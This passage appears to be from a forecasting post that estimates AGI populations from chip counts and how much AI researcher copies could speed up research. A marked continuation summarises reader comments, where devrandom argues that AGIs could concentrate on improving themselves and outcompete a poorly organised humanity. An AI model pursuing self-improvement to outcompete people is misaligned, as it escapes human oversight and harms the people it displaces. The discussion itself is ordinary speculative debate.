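Whether a population of AGIs seems big depends largely on what it is compared with. Even one model running on all the world's AI chips would add at most about 4% to the world's workforce. Epoch AI similarly considers its estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI too few to cause explosive growth in the world economy.

In AI research, much smaller numbers could matter. If a developer with 7 million H100e used 6% of its compute to run AI researchers, the AIs would do the work of 340,000 to 3.4 million people, or 34 to 340 times the combined staff of all the frontier companies. With λ at 0.5, that would mean 6 to 18 times as much research output, provided the AGIs had enough compute for experiments.

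Readers of devrandom's post disagreed about what a million AGIs could achieve in a world that already has 8 billion people. One reader thought the post needed to explain how AGIs could outcompete so many people. devrandom answered that people are poorly organised and busy keeping civilisation running, while AGIs could concentrate on improving themselves. The reader replied that if AI research were the most valuable thing to do, many more people would already be doing it, so another 1.6 million researchers might not change much at first. Another commenter expected a large group of AGIs to resemble a human organisation, which can do far more work than one person but isn't much smarter.
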